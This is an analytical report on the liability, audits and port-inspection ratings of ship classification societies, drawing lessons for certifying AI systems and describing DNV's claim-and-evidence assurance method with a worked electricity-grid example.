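Spain sued ABS in 2003 for more than $1 billion plus punitive damages, but the trial court ruled that ABS owed Spain no duty of care (*Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al*, 2010). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, left that question open. It assumed that a duty existed and dismissed the claim for lack of evidence that ABS had been reckless (*Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping*, 2012). Spain had to prove recklessness, defined as disregarding an obvious and unjustifiably high risk, because it had conceded that classification societies are not liable for mere carelessness.

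Much of Spain's evidence came from ABS's own attempts to improve. In February 2000, after the loss of the Erika, ABS proposed stricter rules for older tankers and said that societies needed to impose them "immediately". One rule, which required two surveyors on every special survey, took effect on 1 July 2001. That was six weeks after the Prestige's last special survey, during which ABS never had more than one surveyor on board at a time. Another proposed rule would have required a computer analysis of where an ageing hull was likely to crack or corrode, but the societies did not adopt it. In October 2001, after a structural failure on the tanker Castor, ABS concluded that combined tanks needed annual inspections too, but it had not changed its practice by May 2002.

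The judges held that a proposal to reduce a risk does not prove that the risk was obvious. This seems right, since a society could otherwise best avoid liability by never suggesting improvements. They also gave weight to the fact that no society then used such software to survey existing ships. This is more troubling because societies agree many of their requirements together through IACS, so a shared weakness would count in favour of each of them.

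An ABS subsidiary had run the software on two tankers built to nearly the same plans as the Prestige, and had found areas prone to fatigue and corrosion. ABS did not pass the results to the Prestige's surveyors. Its chief surveyor testified that sister ships age differently depending on their cargo, routes and water temperature, and Spain offered no evidence that these three ships had operated in similar conditions. Spain also alleged that the captain had faxed a warning of serious defects in August 2002, but he had addressed it to the subsidiary, and there was no evidence that it reached ABS itself.

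Spain's lawyers had based their case on misconduct at headquarters, which helped them get it judged under American law. As a result, the surveys in China and the Emirates mattered little, and so did an incident in 2000 when ABS's Dubai office failed to support a surveyor in a dispute with the ship's operators. A classification society that works in dozens of countries can be hard to hold accountable in any one of them. ITIC notes that Spain did not appeal and that the judgment is final.

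### Claims by cargo owners and shipowners

English law has been even more protective of classification societies. In February 1986 the bulk carrier Nicholas H developed cracks in its hull on a voyage from South America and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor for Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (now ClassNK) recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The owners objected because they would have had to unload the cargo, and the surveyor changed his mind and accepted temporary welding. The ship sailed on 2 March. The welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank a week after leaving port.

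The cargo was worth more than $6 million. Its owners recovered about $500,000 from the shipowners, whose liability the law limits according to the ship's tonnage, and sued the society for the rest. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed for the sake of argument that the surveyor's carelessness had sunk the ship, but held by four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

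Lord Steyn, for the majority, reasoned that international rules had already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who could insure the shortfall. He thought that making classification societies liable would upset this division, because they would pass the cost on to shipowners. He also stressed that the society made no profit and worked for safety at sea. Lord Lloyd, dissenting, said that a repairer who carelessly left a ship unseaworthy would have to compensate the cargo owners, and he saw no reason to treat the surveyor who advised the repairer differently. His comparison is hard to rebut here, because the surveyor knew the cargo was on board and could in practice have kept the ship in port.

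The majority's reasoning may not extend to claims for death or injury. Lord Lloyd thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, and De Bruyne considers such a claim more likely to succeed in England than one for lost property. The Dutch supreme court made a similar distinction in 2004, after a certified vessel with a corroded bottom capsized and damaged a dredging installation. It held that the inspection rules existed to protect safety in general and not the installation owner's finances.

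Shipowners have a weaker claim than any of these outsiders. In June 1984 ABS certified the Sundancer, a car ferry that its owner had converted into a cruise ship. Less than two weeks later the ship struck a rock off British Columbia. It was designed to survive flooding in any two compartments, but water spread further through two holes in a bulkhead and a drainage system without valves, and the ship sank at a pier. ABS had reported neither defect. The owner sued for $264 million, about 3,100 times the $85,000 fee ABS had charged.

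In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the Second Circuit took the gap between the fee and the damages claimed as strong evidence that neither side had meant the fee to cover such a risk. More importantly, the owner had controlled the conversion and was responsible for the ship's condition. The court compared the owner to a driver who causes an accident and then sues the authority that issued the driving licence. It expressly distinguished the owner's claim from that of an injured outsider who had relied on the certificate.

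### Sharing a state's immunity

The Sundancer's owner faced a second obstacle. ABS had issued the ship's legally required safety certificates for the Bahamas, whose law gives immunity to those who carry out such work in good faith. ABS had no such immunity for the certificate of class, which served private purposes, but the court found that the owner had suffered no damage from it.

RINA tried a broader version of this defence in the Erika case. States generally cannot be sued in foreign courts for exercising public power, though they can be sued over commercial dealings. RINA claimed to share Malta's immunity. The criminal court rejected the claim because RINA had inspected the ship in its owner's interest. The Court of Appeal thought that immunity could cover even private classification, since the legal certificates depend on class, but held that RINA had given it up by taking part in the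 trial. The Cour de cassation agreed that RINA had given it up and did not decide how far the immunity extended.

The question came up again after the ferry Al Salam Boccaccio '98 sank in the Red Sea in February 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. RINA had classed and certified the ship, which flew Panama's flag. In 2012 a court in Genoa, where RINA is based, accepted RINA's claim of immunity in a case brought by an association of victims' families. In a later case brought by survivors and relatives, the same court asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

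The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Rina* (2020) that a certifier's work is not an exercise of public power merely because a state delegated it or because it serves a public purpose. The certifier must use powers that go beyond the ordinary law between private parties. RINA could rely on immunity only so far as its work expressed Panama's public powers, according to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-641/18 LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020). The Genoa court had to apply that test. The ruling made it possible for the lawsuit to proceed but did not decide whether RINA had been careless.

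France has pursued ABS over the Prestige in its own courts. The Court of Appeal of Bordeaux denied ABS immunity for its classification work, according to the CML CMI Database, and the Cour de cassation (2019) rejected ABS's appeal. This kind of claim may therefore survive in Bordeaux, although it failed in New York and would probably fail in London.

### Whether liability makes certificates more accurate

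De Bruyne argues that the threat of damages can make certificates more reliable. A classification society that expects to pay for its mistakes has a financial reason to avoid them, and as a commercial organisation it can weigh the costs more coolly than, say, a motorist. De Bruyne's evidence that liability changes behaviour is mixed, and none of it comes from ship surveys. In one study of American hospitals, preventable harm to patients rose after states capped malpractice damages, but De Bruyne acknowledges other studies in which liability had less effect than economists expected.

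The economic argument fits in one line. Extra care pays for the certifier if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D* > *c*

where *p*₀ is the probability of a failure without the extra care, *p*₁ the probability with it, *D* the damages the certifier would bear and *c* the cost of the care.

In a hypothetical case, a more thorough inspection of an old tanker's tanks costs $50,000 and cuts the probability of a major spill over the next five years from 0.5% to 0.3%. A spill would do $200 million of damage. The inspection therefore prevents $400,000 of expected damage, eight times its cost, so it is worth doing. Whether the classification society gains from doing it depends on what share of the damage the society would have to pay for.

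| Liability of the society (invented figures) | Damages it expects to bear after a spill | Expected saving from the inspection | Worth $50,000 to the society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $200 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Capped at $30 million | $30 million | $60,000 | Yes |
| Full, but victims win only one case in ten | $20 million | $40,000 | No |
| Capped at $5 million | $5 million | $10,000 | No |
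| Immune | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The society breaks even at $25 million. A liability cap above that figure doesn't change its decision, while a cap below it affects the decision as immunity would. Obstacles to winning in court, like those Spain met, can also have the same effect as a cap.

In the table, the society pays for every spill, however careful it was. If it is liable only when careless, and a court would accept the inspection as sufficient care, the society pays nothing for a spill once it has done the inspection. That would save it 0.5% of $200 million, or $1 million, under full liability, but only $25,000 under a $5 million cap. A society also has reasons to be careful besides lawsuits, since it may lose customers after a scandal and regulators can fine it or withdraw its recognition.

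De Bruyne's main concern is that the societies' public role lowers *D*, partly through immunity and partly through EU law. EU law lets a flag state recover from a society the compensation it has had to pay because of the society's mistakes, but allows the amount to be limited unless the society acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Judges may also hesitate to impose duties on a body doing the state's work. De Bruyne suggests that societies might have to prove they were careful and that the law should restrict their immunity. De Bruyne also suggests that, in the longer term, flag states could pay for statutory work or societies could choose between their two roles. The EU ruling of 2020 has since weakened the immunity defence, but only within the EU.

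### Whether anyone would certify

The usual objection to unlimited liability is that nobody would be willing to certify ships. The Second Circuit said in the Sundancer case that the industry could not survive under such liability. Lord Steyn feared that classification societies would become defensive and might refuse to survey "the very vessels which most urgently require independent examination".

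The invented tanker shows why, because even after the thorough inspection it has a 0.3% chance of a $200 million spill. A society that had to pay for every spill would need to add $600,000 to its fee to cover that risk. Few owners of old tankers could afford this, and some would look for a less scrupulous society or for trade that doesn't require classification.

But liability would only move an existing $600,000 cost from the coast to the society, and then to the shipowner. If the price led owners to scrap the worst tankers, that might be the right result. A society liable only for carelessness would also owe much less than $600,000, provided courts could reliably tell a careless survey from an unlucky one.

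Lord Lloyd doubted that liability would ruin Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, noting that ABS, another non-profit society, had earned $11 million on revenues of $122 million in 1990. Those figures support his view for a $5.7 million cargo claim, which insurance could cover, but not for a claim the size of Spain's, which was about ninety times ABS's 1990 income. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a society, raising them further cannot make it more careful, because it has nothing more to lose. RINA was still in business in 2020, eight years after the final Erika ruling, but it shared that liability with one of the world's largest oil companies.

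A high cap seems the best compromise. In the example, a cap of $30 million keeps the inspection worthwhile and cuts the remaining expected liability from $600,000 to $90,000. Setting the figure is difficult because legislators would need to know how much an extra inspection reduces the risk, and even the classification societies may not know this.

### What an AI certifier would be exposed to

An AI certifier's liability would depend first on who is entitled to rely on the certificate. Suppose a developer pays a certifier to assess software that screens job applicants. An employer buys the software because of the certificate, and it then wrongly rejects hundreds of people. Like the Sundancer's owner, the developer would struggle to blame the certifier for a product it had built and controlled itself. The employer resembles the cargo owners of the Nicholas H, and the applicants never saw the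 certificate. Their losses are also financial, which courts compensate less readily than injuries. A patient harmed by a certified diagnostic system would probably have a better claim. Legislators could change any of these positions, and some proposals would protect certified developers from lawsuits.

The scope of the certificate matters as much. A certifier takes on far less liability by stating that one version of a system passed listed tests on a given date than by stating that the system is safe, but the narrower statement is correspondingly less useful to the buyer. Certifiers will be tempted to narrow their wording until they risk almost no liability. If a government delegates certification to them, they may also claim its immunity, as RINA did. The EU court's test would make that claim difficult for a certifier that only checks systems against technical rules.

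Finally, a claimant has to trace the harm to the assessment. The experts on the Erika could do so because the corrosion was in tanks that RINA surveyed, had built up slowly and exceeded a known limit. An AI developer may change a system the week after its assessment, and a user may use it for something the certifier never tested. Unless the developer keeps a copy of the version that the certifier examined, nobody may be able to show that the fault was already there. Even then, a court would ask what a competent assessor should have found. While testing methods are still new, the court may have little to compare the certifier with except the practice of other certifiers, a comparison that helped ABS.

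## Who checks the classification societies: port inspections and EU recognition

Shipowners can take their ships, and their fees, to another society, so each society has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals. IACS, the IMO and the European Union all have rules against competing on leniency. Government inspectors also board ships in port. Twenty-seven countries in Europe and North America coordinate these inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which publishes the results for each certifier.

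### Changing society to avoid repairs

Four societies classed the Erika at different times, according to *Others sink in Erika's wake* in Liability Risk and Insurance. TradeWinds described a smaller ship, the Transatlantic, as an example of "class jumping", or changing society in the hope of more lenient treatment. Single cases are weak evidence of this motive, because owners also change society to get lower fees or better service.

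Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, analyzed six years of port inspections covering 7,500 vessels. They used a bivariate probit model to estimate jointly whether a ship changed its flag and whether it changed its society. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to make these changes, as were ships that had made them before. This is consistent with the suspicion that some owners are trying to avoid inspections. But a worn-out ship may also be more likely to be sold, and its new owner may prefer a different society. A change of society also doesn't prove that the new one was more lenient.

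One stated aim of *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), the main EU law on ship inspection organisations, is to stop owners switching classification societies to avoid repairs. Under the detailed rules in IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), the new society must notify the old one within two working days of the owner's request. The old society then has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and conditions of class, and a month to make its survey records available, including measurements of corroded steel.

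The bulk carrier in the earlier example was delivered in April 2027, and its owner has to replace thin steel in a ballast tank by 30 September 2039. If the owner moves the ship to a new society in August 2039, the September deadline still applies. If the owner waits until October and hasn't made the repair, it is overdue, and the new society cannot issue even an interim certificate until the owner has completed it as the old society specified. Once the ship is 15 years old, in April 2042, the old society itself has to clear any overdue repair before the new one can issue a certificate.

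The new society must also survey the ship. For example, Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* requires a full special survey, including docking, of any ship aged 20 years or more.

These rules make it hard for an owner to avoid fixing a known defect by changing societies, but they have gaps. If the old society does not reply within three working days, the new one may rely on records the owner supplies. The IACS procedure binds only societies in the IACS quality scheme. IMO's *Guidelines for Administrations to Ensure the Adequacy of Transfer of Class-Related Matters* apply the same principle to all recognised organisations, but flag states have to implement them. Transfer rules also cannot address defects that the old society never recorded.

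### Audits of the societies

Transfer rules are of little use if the new society does poor work on all its ships. Outside audits of IACS members are meant to prevent such poor work. According to IACS's *FAQs*, these audits began in the early 1990s and take place every year. The auditors check each member against ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, and IACS's own requirements, and issue a statement of compliance. BSI, the British standards body, issued ABS's statement for 2025.

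The auditors examine paperwork in head offices, but IACS (2023) also provides for "vertical contract audits", which follow a single job through to the surveyor's work. Within each society, managers must review every surveyor's competence annually, according to IACS.

However, under IACS's *Quality Commitment*, each member selects its own auditor from those that meet the scheme's requirements. The societies have much the same choice over their auditors as shipowners have over them, and may be similarly tempted to choose a lenient one. IACS relies on observers to counter this. Its operations centre attends a selection of audits each year, and an IMO observer chooses several more and reports to the Maritime Safety Committee. Members of an advisory committee also attend at least two audits a year, according to IACS's *Advisory Committee (AVC)*, although three IACS officials sit on the committee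 because of their posts.

Societies outside IACS may escape these audits, but the IMO's code for recognised organisations, adopted in June 2013, applies to any body that certifies ships for a flag state. Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)* reproduces several of its provisions. An organisation must use surveyors employed only by it, except for radio surveys, and must cooperate with port inspectors. The flag state must make sure the organisation complies, but a state that earns fees from its register may be reluctant to drop a certifier that shipowners like. The code is therefore probably less effective in the flag states that need it most.

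### Recognition by the European Union

An EU flag state can authorise only those classification societies that the European Commission has recognised, as EUR-Lex's *EU sea safety* explains. Under the regulation, shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a recognised society, and the society may not inspect ships whose owners it has business, personal or family links with. It also may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue, though it still depends on shipowners as a group.

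The Commission and the country that proposed an organisation reassess it together at least every two years. Under EU law, the Commission's inspectors may visit the organisation's regional offices and inspect ships at random, whether in service or under construction. Recognised organisations must make their certificates conditional on the owner allowing these inspectors on board, and they cannot use a confidentiality clause to withhold information. The Commission can therefore compare a society's survey report with the ship itself.

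If a society's performance worsens, the Commission can order it to correct the problem by a deadline. The Commission can also impose fines for serious shortcomings and add periodic penalties until the society acts. The European Union capped the total at 5% of the society's average annual turnover from the relevant work over three years. A society with ABS's 1990 revenue of $122 million would face at most about $6 million if all its work fell under the regulation. That is much less than the damages after a large oil spill, but the Commission can impose fines before an accident happens.

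The Commission must withdraw recognition from a society whose repeated and serious failures pose an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment. It must also do so if the society refuses to pay a fine or tries to get an insurer or anyone else to cover it, although societies can insure themselves against many claims for damages.

The regulation also made the recognised organisations set up an independent body, QACE, to assess their quality systems. QACE certified the Indian Register of Shipping for three years from April 2022. It said that it witnesses the audits that accredited auditors carry out under ISO 9001 and the IACS scheme (QACE, 2022). The Commission assesses QACE. These layers make an auditor's error less likely to go unnoticed, but people at the upper levels mostly watch others check procedures and may learn little about the condition of the ships.

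### How port inspectors rate the certifiers

Port inspectors examine the ships themselves. According to the Paris MoU's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, found deficiencies in 9,879 and detained the ship in 688. The member countries also banned 19 ships from their ports.

When an inspector detains a ship, the fault may lie with the crew, the owner or the organisation that certified it. Under the Paris MoU criteria, a deficiency can count against an organisation only if it issued or endorsed the relevant legally required certificate and carried out the last survey for it. Serious corrosion, cracking or buckling counts unless it has clearly arisen since that survey. A fault in most equipment counts only if the survey took place less than 90 days earlier or the fault clearly existed when the survey was done. Accidental damage never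 counts. The 2025 figures for individual organisations add up to 101 detentions for which inspectors blamed a certifier, roughly one in seven of all detentions.

The Paris MoU then rates each organisation on its results over three years. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives two limits:

upper limit = *Np* + 0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

lower limit = *Np* − 0.5 − *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

Here *N* is the number of inspections and *p* is the acceptable rate of detentions, which the Paris MoU sets at 2% for recognised organisations. *z* is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% certainty, and the 0.5 adjusts for detentions coming in whole numbers. An organisation with more detentions than the upper limit is rated "low", or "very low" in extreme cases. One with fewer than the lower limit is rated "high", and those in between are rated "medium".

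The Bulgarian Register of Shipping, for example, had 273 inspections between 2023 and 2025. At 2%, the expected number of detentions is 5.46, and the square root is 2.31. The upper limit is therefore 5.46 + 0.5 + 1.645 × 2.31, or about 9.8, and the lower limit is about 1.2. Inspectors attributed 11 detentions to it, which is above the upper limit, so its rating is low.

The latest table gives 11 organisations a high rating, 18 a medium one and three a low one. These are some of the results, with the percentages calculated from the published numbers:

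| Organisation | IACS member? | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions attributed to it | Rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Yes | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | Yes | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| Lloyd's Register | Yes | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | High |
| Bureau Veritas | Yes | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% | High |
| RINA | Yes | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| ClassNK | Yes | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
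| Russian Maritime Register of Shipping | Expelled in 2022 | 146 | 0 | 0% | High |
| Turkish Lloyd | Yes | 325 | 3 | 0.92% | Medium |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | No | 700 | 8 | 1.14% | Medium |
| Indian Register of Shipping | Yes | 259 | 4 | 1.54% | Medium |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | No | 539 | 14 | 2.60% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | No | 273 | 11 | 4.03% | Low |
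| Organisations grouped as "Other" | No | 342 | 35 | 10.23% | Low |

Inspectors use the ratings to help decide which ships to examine. An owner who picks a badly rated organisation therefore risks more inspections and delays, which is a commercial reason not to choose the most lenient one.

But 2% is a generous limit, given that the average in 2025 was 0.43%. DNV could have had almost thirteen times as many detentions and kept its high rating, because its lower limit is 335. The method also favours some small organisations. Intermaritime Certification Services has a high rating because none of its 78 inspections led to a detention that inspectors blamed on it. An organisation with a true rate of 2% would have about a one-in-five chance of the same record.

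The Paris MoU plans to change the method on 6 July 2027. According to its *Information on new RO performance calculation*, an organisation will then need a rate below the overall average to be rated high, and one with a rate of at least twice the average will be rated low. On the 2023–2025 figures, the average across the listed organisations is about 0.41%, so ClassNK would drop to medium and the Phoenix Register to low.

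The actual results will differ, because inspectors will stop deciding whether the certifier was responsible. They will select the certificate that covers each deficiency, and the deficiency will count against whichever organisation issued or endorsed that certificate. This should make the figures more consistent from port to port, but a society may be marked down for damage that occurred after its surveyor left. An organisation may also be linked to ships it had little to do with. The *PSC Annual Report 2025* from the Indian Register (IRS) counts eight detentions of ships that another society classed and for which IRS had provided only limited certification.

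### What the detention figures can show

Detention rates differ greatly between certifiers. Together, the twelve IACS members had 172 attributed detentions in about 69,400 inspections, a rate of 0.25%. The other organisations had 130 in about 4,800, or 2.7%, about eleven times as high. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear how much of the gap reflects better surveying. The ratings are not adjusted for the age, type or flag of the ships, which matter a great deal. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2.0%. If owners of old cargo ships tend to use small certifiers, those certifiers would look worse even if all surveyors were equally careful. Inspectors also choose ships partly by risk, so the inspected ships are not a random sample. On the other hand, a certifier that accepts mostly bad ships has chosen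 to do so, and the attribution rules exclude many faults that a surveyor could not have caught.

Researchers cannot tell from the figures how many accidents classification prevents. They would need to compare classed ships with otherwise similar unclassed ones, and too few large merchant ships are unclassed. A detention also doesn't mean that a ship was close to an accident. Fire safety and seafarers' health and welfare are among the largest categories of deficiency, and many of the faults would never sink a ship. Conversely, a port inspector would probably have missed the design weakness in the MOL Comfort.

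The system has not eliminated lenient certifiers. The share of inspections that led to a detention rose from 3.86% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025, and the Paris MoU sees signs that the quality of some certifiers has declined. The higher detention rate does not prove that ships are becoming more dangerous, since inspectors may have become stricter or better at selecting bad ships to inspect.

### Tankers under sanctions

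All these checks work best on owners who need a reputable certificate. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, leading Western societies stopped classing many tankers that carried Russian oil because of sanctions, regardless of the ships' condition. Many of those tankers continued to trade.

Some of these tankers found another leading certifier in the Indian Register, an IACS member that was certifying Russian tankers by June 2022. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping also continued to operate after its expulsion from IACS. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* describes "dark" ships, which hide their activities to evade sanctions, moving to less-established flags after some larger registries refused them. Some use false flags, flying the flag of a country that never registered them, so they cannot have valid certificates from that country. These tankers now range from ships with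 a certificate from an IACS member to ships with invalid certificates, and the number in each group is uncertain.

Port inspections in Europe reveal little about classification societies whose ships rarely call there. The Russian Register has kept its high rating even though nearly all its ships have stopped coming. The rating rests on 146 inspections in 2023–2025, none of which led to a detention attributed to the register. The previous table, from the Paris MoU (2025), listed 476 inspections for 2022–2024. Since the two periods share two years, the difference suggests about 330 more inspections in 2022 than in 2025, when there were fewer than ten.

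Inspectors detained only 2.7% of the oil tankers they examined in 2025, below the average for all ships. The Paris MoU acknowledges that some substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. If a tanker among them broke up as the Erika did, its oil could reach the coast of a country that never had the chance to inspect the ship. Coastal states do have some power over falsely flagged ships, because these are legally stateless and any state may enforce its laws against them.

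The tankers do have to unload somewhere, and inspectors there may examine them under another regional agreement. But a country that wants the oil has less reason to detain the ship carrying it. The societies that withdrew also can no longer pressure the owners by threatening to take away their certificates. That may be acceptable for the sake of enforcing sanctions, but it leaves some old tankers with weaker supervision than before.

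### The inspector that AI lacks

Port inspectors routinely check certified ships, and they work for a public authority that neither wrote the class rules nor took a fee for the certificate. AI certification has no equivalent yet. Some governments test leading AI models, but mostly by agreement with the developers, and they do not publish failure rates for the private auditors who assessed the same systems. Without such figures, a buyer has little way to tell a strict AI certifier from a lenient one.

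A ship has to enter port to earn money, and an inspector can keep it there until the owner fixes any faults. But an AI company can serve customers from a data centre in another country, so a regulator would need legal powers to see the system and to suspend its use. With those powers, the regulator could select certified systems at random, repeat some of the certifier's tests and record any failures against the certifier. It would also need a version of the 90-day test to decide who was at fault. Software can change a lot in 90 days, so it would be better to compare the system with a stored copy of the certified version.

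This could work for common products such as hiring software, where a regulator might check hundreds of certified systems. There are far fewer frontier developers. The Paris MoU's current table excludes organisations with fewer than 60 inspections in three years, and an auditor of frontier AI might complete only ten audits in that time. If such an auditor wrongly passed one developer in ten, it would have about a 35% chance of a clean record over those ten audits. A public inspector of frontier AI would therefore have to examine individual audits in depth, as the Commission's inspectors can when they board a ship to check a society's work.

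## DNV's method for assuring AI systems

DNV has classed ships since 1864 and now also publishes a method for assuring AI. *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) is a 73-page "recommended practice" for systems that contain AI, such as a self-steering ferry or a medical device. Class rules give a shipyard fixed requirements, such as a minimum hull strength. DNV-RP-0671 instead describes how to work out the requirements for a particular system and how to show that the system meets them, which makes it closer to risk-based approval than to a rule book.

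### Claims and evidence

The method produces an assurance case, a structured argument that starts with a claim about the system, divides it into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. DNV's *AssuranceOps* compares this to a lawyer building a case in court.

Assurance cases are older than modern AI. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) note in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* that interest in them grew after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry wanted operators to present a safety case and update it regularly and after any major change. Makers of medical devices and cars now use assurance cases too. Jin and Kapusta (2025) also apply them to AI, proposing a claims-based framework for the US Department of Defense that is separate from DNV's.

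DNV's process has four steps:

1. Define the basis. The assessors describe the whole system and its surroundings, identify the people with an interest in it, and turn those interests into claims.
2. Plan the work. They choose how to support each claim, and put the most effort where the uncertainty and the possible harm are greatest.
3. Substantiate the claims. They gather evidence from tests, simulations and monitoring.
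4. Evaluate the risks. They decide whether the evidence justifies confidence in the claims. If it does not, they gather more or the developer changes the system.

The assessors then repeat the steps as the system changes.

The first step covers the whole system because faults can arise from how its parts work together. DNV gives the example of a ship that uses a vision model to detect obstacles. Testing the model alone can't show that the ship can navigate safely in fog, because that also depends on how the navigation system responds when the model's output is uncertain.

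The assessment also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. McGeorge and Glomsrud, both of DNV, discuss robotaxis that have obstructed emergency services. Such a car may be safe for its passengers and still delay an ambulance. Assessors who considered only the car and nearby road users would miss the risk to the patient, and would have no reason to write a claim about keeping out of emergency lanes.

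In March 2026 DNV launched a position paper with nearly the same title as its recommended practice, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. DNV (2026) lists four foundations of trustworthy AI: a model of the entire system, a modular approach to risk, claims linked to evidence, and assurance that continues as the system changes. All four were already principles in the 2023 document. The position paper puts more weight on connecting assurance to MLOps, the routines that software teams use to train, release and monitor machine-learning models. This connection is meant to send new test results straight into the assurance case, because a case updated by hand soon describes an old version of the system.

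### Modules and contracts

DNV's researchers first tried to write a single assurance case for the safe navigation of an autonomous ferry. They found this impractical because the argument needed too many claims with too many links between them, and the companies responsible for different parts did not necessarily want to show each other all the details.

They therefore divided the case into modules and connected these with "assurance contracts", an idea from software engineering. A contract has the form

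*K* = (*A*, *G*)

where *G* is a guarantee about what a component does and *A* is the set of assumptions it needs. The component satisfies the contract if *G* holds whenever all the assumptions hold. On the ferry, the component that observes the surroundings guarantees predictions of where obstacles will be. The motion planner assumes that it receives those predictions, and guarantees to choose a next position that keeps the ferry safe. A third component guarantees to move the ferry there.

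The assessors can then examine the modules separately. For each contract, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption were true. For each link between components, they ask whether one component could meet its guarantee while the other component's assumption about it was false. For example, a supplier might guarantee that its sensor detects objects longer than two metres, when the planner's designers assumed that the sensor would also detect a swimmer.

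Written assumptions might have helped with the MOL Comfort, where an unstated safety margin had to cover the sideways pressure on the bottom plates. If someone had thought of that pressure, a contract for the hull would have had to specify how much of it the strength figure allowed for. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that assessors need strong knowledge of a technology to be sure that a list of assumptions is complete. Developers of large neural networks usually lack that knowledge.

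The method also works best on systems built from separate parts. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) says that most autonomous systems now coming to market are modular, but that researchers are also working on single networks that do the whole job of navigation. Such a network has few internal boundaries at which to write a contract. A general-purpose chatbot has the further problem that nobody can list all the tasks its users will give it.

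### An AI tool on a power grid

In 2026 DNV applied its ideas to electricity in *Managing AI system risk within energy networks through digital trust*. According to OE Digital's *DNV calls for stronger AI assurance in energy grids*, the company thinks concerns about data quality, governance and model behaviour are keeping many AI tools for energy networks at the pilot stage.

Suppose an electricity network company wants an AI tool to decide when the electric cars in a town may charge. The town's substation can carry 40 megawatts (MW). A machine-learning model forecasts all other demand for each half-hour of the next day, and a scheduling program fits the charging into the remaining capacity. The figures are invented.

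The assessors start with the people affected. The network company wants to protect the substation, and drivers want enough charge by morning. Residents who use medical equipment at home need an uninterrupted supply. Households in streets with weak cables may object if their cars always charge last. Each interest leads to at least one claim, and some of them conflict. The table covers only the network company's claim.

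| | Top claim: the whole tool | Sub-claim 1: the forecasting model | Sub-claim 2: the scheduling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Load stays at or below 40 MW in at least 99.9% of half-hours | Demand exceeds the forecast by more than 3 MW in at most 0.1% of half-hours | Forecast demand plus scheduled charging never exceeds 37 MW |
| Main assumptions | The forecast is rarely more than 3 MW too low; the program respects its limit; chargers obey the schedule | Meter readings arrive on time; the temperature is between −10 and 35 °C | Forecast demand without the cars is below 37 MW |
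| Evidence | Simulations of the whole town; a three-month trial | A test on a year of data that the developers kept out of training | A mathematical check of the code; simulated days with missing or wrong data |

The top claim follows from the sub-claims by arithmetic. The program plans for no more than 37 MW, and the forecast is at most 3 MW too low in 99.9% of half-hours, so the total stays within 40 MW in at least 99.9% of them. This holds only if the chargers follow the schedule, so the trial has to include real drivers.

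A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the first sub-claim allows about 17 large errors. Suppose the test finds nine. If errors were independent, a model with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would do this well only about 2% of the time, so the result would be fairly strong evidence that the model meets the sub-claim. But one freezing evening could produce four large errors. If all nine came from only three evenings, the evidence is much weaker than it would be from 17,520 independent half-hours, and the assessors should ask for data from more winters.

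Glomsrud and colleagues distinguish three types of evidence. The results from the test year are observations of the model's behaviour. A study of how the model uses temperature to predict demand would give insight into its workings. The supplier's record with earlier forecasting models is circumstantial evidence and should count least here, because a competent supplier can still produce a bad model.

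The company should also prepare for the half-hours in which the forecast is wrong. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) warn in *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, that an AI model may meet conditions it was never trained for without setting off any alarm. People also become worse at monitoring a system as it grows more capable and complex. The DNV team therefore stresses safeguards that detect danger independently of the software. In the town, an ordinary relay could measure the current at the substation and disconnect the chargers if it rose too high. A forecast error would then leave some cars uncharged but would not damage the substation.

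### When the company retrains the model

Two years later, many households have installed heat pumps, and the company retrains the forecasting model on recent data. The old test results are for a model that is no longer in use, so the company has to test the new version on data that its developers have not used for training.

If the new model also keeps its large errors below 0.1%, the company needs to replace only the evidence in the forecasting module. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, designed the links between modules to allow this. The top claim depends on an assumption about how accurate the forecast is, not on which model produces it.

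Suppose the new model is better on average but is more than 3 MW too low in 0.3% of half-hours, mostly on cold evenings. The first sub-claim is then false, despite the lower average error. The company could keep the old model for a while or improve the new one. If the new model is more than 5 MW too low in only 0.1% of half-hours, the company could also lower the program's limit from 37 to 35 MW. That would restore the top claim but reopen the scheduling module and leave less capacity for charging, so the company would have to check again whether drivers get enough charge by morning.

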